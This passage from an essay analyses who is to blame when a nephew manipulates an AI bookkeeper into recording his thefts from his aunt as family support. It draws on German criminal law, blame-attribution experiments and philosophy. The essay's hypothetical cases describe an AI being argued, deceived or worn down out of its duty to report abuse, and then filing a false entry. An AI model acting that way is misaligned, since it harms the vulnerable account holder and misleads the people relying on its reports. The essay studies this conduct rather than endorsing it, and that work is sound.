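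The comparison with black magic is not quite fair, because a spell harms nobody, while a slashed painting is ruined whatever its attacker believed. Moral blame also works differently from a rule that courts have to administer. A man who destroys a painting because he sincerely believes it will save millions of people is alarmingly gullible but hardly callous. Kretschmer's worry does apply to AI in practice. If an AI accepts any catastrophe a user describes and then calculates what would prevent it, a user can get almost anything by inventing a large enough catastrophe. A careful AI would ask for evidence of the catastrophe before weighing what to do.

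### The people behind the policeman

German law has two main ways to deal with people like H and P, who never touched the florist. An instigator talks someone else into committing a crime, while an indirect perpetrator commits the crime himself by using someone else to carry it out. Koch's simplest example of an indirect perpetrator is a doctor who gives a nurse a syringe of poison, tells her it is a painkiller and has her inject a patient. The nurse is innocent, and the doctor has killed the patient through her. The nephew in version C uses the AI in much the same way when he lies about his aunt's consent.

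The nurse counts as a human tool because she isn't guilty of anything, but R was guilty. Under what German lawyers call the responsibility principle, a person who is criminally responsible for an act cannot also be somebody's tool, so H and P could only have been instigators. A teaching sheet from Universität Tübingen (2025) explains the strict version by arguing that if the person who commits the act keeps some responsibility for it, the person behind him can't have had overriding control. It also gives the standard reply that the law already recognises cases in which several people each control the same crime. Kretschmer answers that accomplices of that sort are equals, whereas an indirect perpetrator is supposed to dominate the person he uses.

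The BGH considered how serious R's error was and how strongly H and P had worked on him, rather than applying a fixed rule. It reasoned that a man who thinks he is doing right lacks the insight that might have stopped him, whether or not he could have avoided the mistake. H and P had deliberately produced R's error and used it to set off and steer the attack. This made them indirect perpetrators and R their tool, though he still acted culpably.

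Koch defends the ruling because H and P did control R. According to Küpper's *Der Täter hinter dem Täter*, many scholars disagree and would convict the people behind such a crime as instigators unless the direct perpetrator's error was unavoidable. Küpper accepts that there can be a perpetrator behind the perpetrator only in narrow exceptions. Kretschmer prefers the responsibility principle because it is predictable, and points out that an instigator faces the same range of sentences as a perpetrator.

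Whether H and P were indirect perpetrators or instigators still affected what they were guilty of. In Germany, a killing counts as murder only if it has an aggravating feature, such as treachery or a base motive. The court could not prove that H and P had intended R's attack on the florist to be treacherous. As indirect perpetrators, they were guilty of attempted murder because of their own base motives. But Kretschmer explains that if they had been instigators, the courts' usual rules would have made them guilty only in connection with manslaughter.

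The lawyers disagree about what to call H and P, but they agree that R is answerable for what he did, even though H and P are guilty too. None of them thinks that R's guilt clears the other two.

The BGH (1994) convicted members of East Germany's National Defence Council as indirect perpetrators of killings by guards at the inner-German border. Unlike R, the guards were under no illusion, and the court treated them as fully responsible. The leaders were also liable because they commanded an organisation in which an order led almost automatically to its result. Scholars who defend this kind of liability usually add that the people at the bottom must be replaceable, so that if one guard refuses, another will shoot. The nephew commands nobody, but the AI is similarly replaceable if he can start a new conversation whenever it refuses. A refusal in one conversation then protects his aunt only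 if it also leads to a report.

### How far the policeman resembles the AI

R resembles the AI in versions A and B because he knew the fact that mattered most, that he was going to stab a woman who had done nothing. H and P persuaded him that a ban he accepted did not apply to this case. The nephew does the same with the AI's order to report abuse. He doesn't dispute that abuse should be reported, but he denies that this is abuse.

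In most other respects R has a stronger excuse than the AI. H and P manipulated him for a long time, exploited his love for H, threatened him with damnation, and lied to him about a danger to millions of people. The nephew in versions A and B tells the AI nothing false about the facts. An AI in R's position would remember a long history of conversations with one user, full of invented emergencies, and might have a training flaw that made it unusually ready to believe that user.

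The AI could also have avoided its error more easily than R. He would have had to tell a lawyer that he was planning a human sacrifice, whereas the AI only had to send the records to whoever receives its reports, which was already its job. If the court was right that R could have avoided his mistake, the AI could presumably have avoided a much less elaborate one, unless it was unable to judge such arguments at all.

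The case is useful as a careful moral judgement about a persuaded wrongdoer, made by people who had to reach a verdict, but it is not a legal precedent for AI. Criminal courts try people, and a German court would probably treat the AI as equipment that the nephew used, like P's knife. It would then not need to ask whether there was a perpetrator behind the perpetrator.

The AI's case differs from R's because it also involves a developer. Nobody designed R to be suggestible, but an AI's susceptibility to arguments about family loyalty comes from training, and the developer could have tested for it.

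### How people assign the blame

*Manipulating Morality* (Phillips and Shaw, 2015) found that people blame a wrongdoer less if a third party who arranged the situation intended that very act, but not if the act differed from what the third party intended. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) found that manipulation made people hold a wrongdoer less responsible, most of all when it bypassed the wrongdoer's mental states. The developer did not want a false entry, but the nephew wanted exactly the one he got, which should make people more lenient towards the AI. The reduction should be smaller than it would be for a victim of brainwashing, because the nephew got the entry by giving the AI something to reason about.

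AI appears in a set of five experiments by Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. The participants, 50 in the first experiment and about 160 in each of the others, were from the UK and the US. They read a short story in which someone hacks bank accounts and the victims lose money. They then rated how far each party caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome, each on its own scale from 0 to 100. The researchers varied who gave the instructions and who carried them out. In the second and third experiments, the average blame was:

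| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The human tells the AI to make money, and it decides to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides on its own to seek money and to hack accounts | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the human to hack accounts, and the human does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells the human to make money, and the human decides to hack accounts | 94 | 26 |

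Participants gave 87 points of blame to a human who followed an order to hack accounts, and 47 to an AI that did the same. They seem to have regarded following an order as a much better excuse for an AI than for a person. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse. The leniency disappeared when the AI chose the crime itself, and choosing the goal as well made almost no further difference.

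The nephew's case falls between the first two rows. Like the first user, he wants the wrongful result and asks for it. But the bookkeeping AI has standing orders to do the opposite, and it considers a reason before it gives in, which makes the false entry look more like its own decision. Whether people would give the AI about 47 points or about 74 probably depends on which of these features they notice. The experiments can't show which, because none of the stories involved a user who argued with the AI about right and wrong. They also measure people's opinions, which may be mistaken. Participants rated the AI's blame on a scale they were given, and some might have denied, if asked, that software can deserve any.

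The fourth experiment added a developer. In one version, a malicious user ordered the hacking, and the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the user only asked for money and left the AI unsupervised, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer a major cause of the loss in both versions. When the user was malicious, they thought the developer was best able to foresee the harm, but they still blamed the user most.

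Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference in how much participants blamed the developer in the two versions. However, the user's behaviour also changed between the versions, so this result does not show that people regard ignoring a test result as no worse than skipping the test. People may blame a careless developer more when the user is innocent than when the user is a criminal.

Including the developer hardly changed the AI's ratings but lowered the user's, especially when the user had only asked for money. In these stories, participants readily blamed an AI and its developer together, which bears on Wasserziehr's worry that blaming AI lets companies escape blame.

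### Whether blame is a fixed sum

Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments assigned more total blame when there were more parties to blame. This does not quite fit the common assumption that blaming the user more leaves less blame for everyone else, which treats the total as fixed. When the user ordered the hacking, the average ratings for user and AI added up to 134 points. The fifth experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a software tool that carried it out. When the user gave the same order, the ratings were 93 points for the user, 48 for the model and 50 for the tool, or 191 in total.

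But blame for the user who had only asked for money did fall, from 50 points to 28, when the machine was described as two components, although the request was the same. The figures come from separate groups of participants, and the second group was several years older on average, so part of the drop may have another cause. The rest looks like a habit of sharing out blame, which is hard to defend because describing the machine differently doesn't make the user's conduct any better.

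In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg uses two stories to argue against treating responsibility as a cake to be divided. In the first, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the man Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, believing there is an 80% chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to act on it and shoots Mouzone dead. In the second story, there is no Omar. Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself, again with an 80% chance of killing him, and Mouzone dies.

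Blomberg argues that Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in both stories. People directly control only their decisions or bodily movements, such as moving their lips or bending a finger. We hold them responsible for a result when they intended and foresaw it and it came about as they expected. Stringer intended and foresaw the killing both times, so whether he used a gun or another man makes no difference to his guilt.

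Omar's involvement changes how many people are guilty. The gun is not to blame for anything, but Omar is fully to blame for what he did, and so is Stringer. By "fully", Blomberg means that the person has no excuse and is to blame in proportion to the harm he intended and foresaw. Stringer may deserve extra blame in the first story, because he turned Omar into a murderer.

Many philosophers would hold Stringer responsible only for telling Omar, or only for Mouzone's death, and would say that the act of killing is Omar's alone. English-speaking courts go further in one respect, usually holding that a free and deliberate act by a second person breaks the link between the first person and the harm. Blomberg therefore thinks that Stringer would escape legal liability everywhere. There may be good legal reasons for such a rule, since people might otherwise fear prosecution for telling the truth.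 As a moral view, it seems much too lenient on Stringer, who wanted Mouzone dead and arranged the killing.

If Blomberg is right, the nephew can be fully to blame for the false entry without reducing the AI's blame. The same follows from the thinner kind of blame that Altehenger, Menges and Schulte defend for AI, since it depends on each agent's own attitudes. The nephew's greed doesn't show how much the AI cared about his aunt. The nephew also can't defend himself by saying that a capable AI looked at the records and agreed with him.

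Stringer told Omar the truth and did not bypass his reasoning. Blomberg could excuse a brainwashed Omar, because he holds people responsible only if they did not acquire their motives through manipulation that bypassed their reasoning. A manipulator can therefore reduce the blame on the person he uses, but he does so by changing what that person knew or could do. R deserved a lighter sentence than a hired killer because he was disturbed and mistaken, not because H and P had already taken most of the blame.

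Compensation divides a fixed sum. If the aunt lost £50,000 and the developer pays her £10,000, the nephew owes her only the remaining £40,000, and a court may have to decide how he and the developer should split the cost. People who argue about "the AI's share" are often thinking of this kind of division. An AI has no money, so its blame doesn't affect the split unless someone uses that blame as a reason not to pay.

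### The developer's share

A developer that trained an AI to report abuse did not intend the false entry, and it isn't to blame just for shaping the AI that wrote the entry. Blomberg thinks a person who recklessly or negligently brings about someone else's wrongdoing can be partly to blame for it. This applies to the developer if it knew, or could easily have found out, that the AI would give in to bad moral arguments about money.

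The developer need not have foreseen this particular nephew. Carro and Lagnado draw a similar distinction about hacking, between foreseeing that an AI might suggest ways to attack banks and foreseeing one attack by one user. The general kind of foresight is usually enough for a developer to act on. Anyone who builds an AI bookkeeper for old people can predict that some relatives will steal from them, and that some of those relatives will try to justify it to the AI. A developer that has written a rule against the AI being argued out of reporting abuse has already foreseen that possibility.

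How much the developer is to blame depends on how easily the AI gives in to manipulation. Suppose it looks after 10,000 accounts, and each year 50 relatives of account holders try to argue it into hiding their thefts. If it gives in to 3% of them, it will hide one or two thefts a year, and if it gives in to 60%, it will hide 30. A developer that measured the 3%, told its customers and arranged for a person to check every large withdrawal has done most of what anyone could ask. A developer that released the 60% model without testing it was negligent, and one that released it knowing the figure was reckless, which is worse. If the developer passed the figure on to the company that runs the bookkeeping service, and the company used the AI without any human checks, the company is to blame as well. The warning counts in the developer's favour because it allowed the company to guard against the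 thefts, but the company's blame does not itself reduce the developer's.

When a user tries hundreds of arguments on copies of the AI, the developer could have predicted that one would eventually work, but not which one. No amount of testing would have removed every weakness, but the developer could still have limited the number of attempts or flagged a user who kept starting again.

The four versions of the story also differ in what they say about the nephew and the developer:

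- In version A, the nephew shares the AI's mistake. Koch says that someone who controls another person through an error must know more than that person does, and this nephew doesn't. He is no puppet master, but he did take his aunt's money without asking her, and on Harman's view his sincerity is no excuse for that.
- In version B, he is closest to H and P, because he uses a moral error that he does not share. The developer's fault in both A and B is a failure to test the AI against arguments of this kind.
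- In version C, he is like the doctor with the syringe. A developer or company that let the AI accept a relative's word about consent has made an ordinary mistake in designing a financial service, and banks knew how to avoid that mistake long before there were language models.
- In version D, he has only worn the AI down. He is an instigator in the everyday sense. This is also the version in which the developer has the least excuse, because repeating a request is the first thing that any tester, or any child, would try.

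The user, the AI and the developer are not all answerable for the same harm. Suppose the nephew had taken £30,000 before the AI asked him about it, and took another £20,000 after it filed the withdrawals as family support. He is to blame for the loss of the whole £50,000. The AI's false entry, and any negligence by the developer that led to it, contributed to the loss of the later £20,000 and of any part of the first £30,000 that a prompt report would have recovered.
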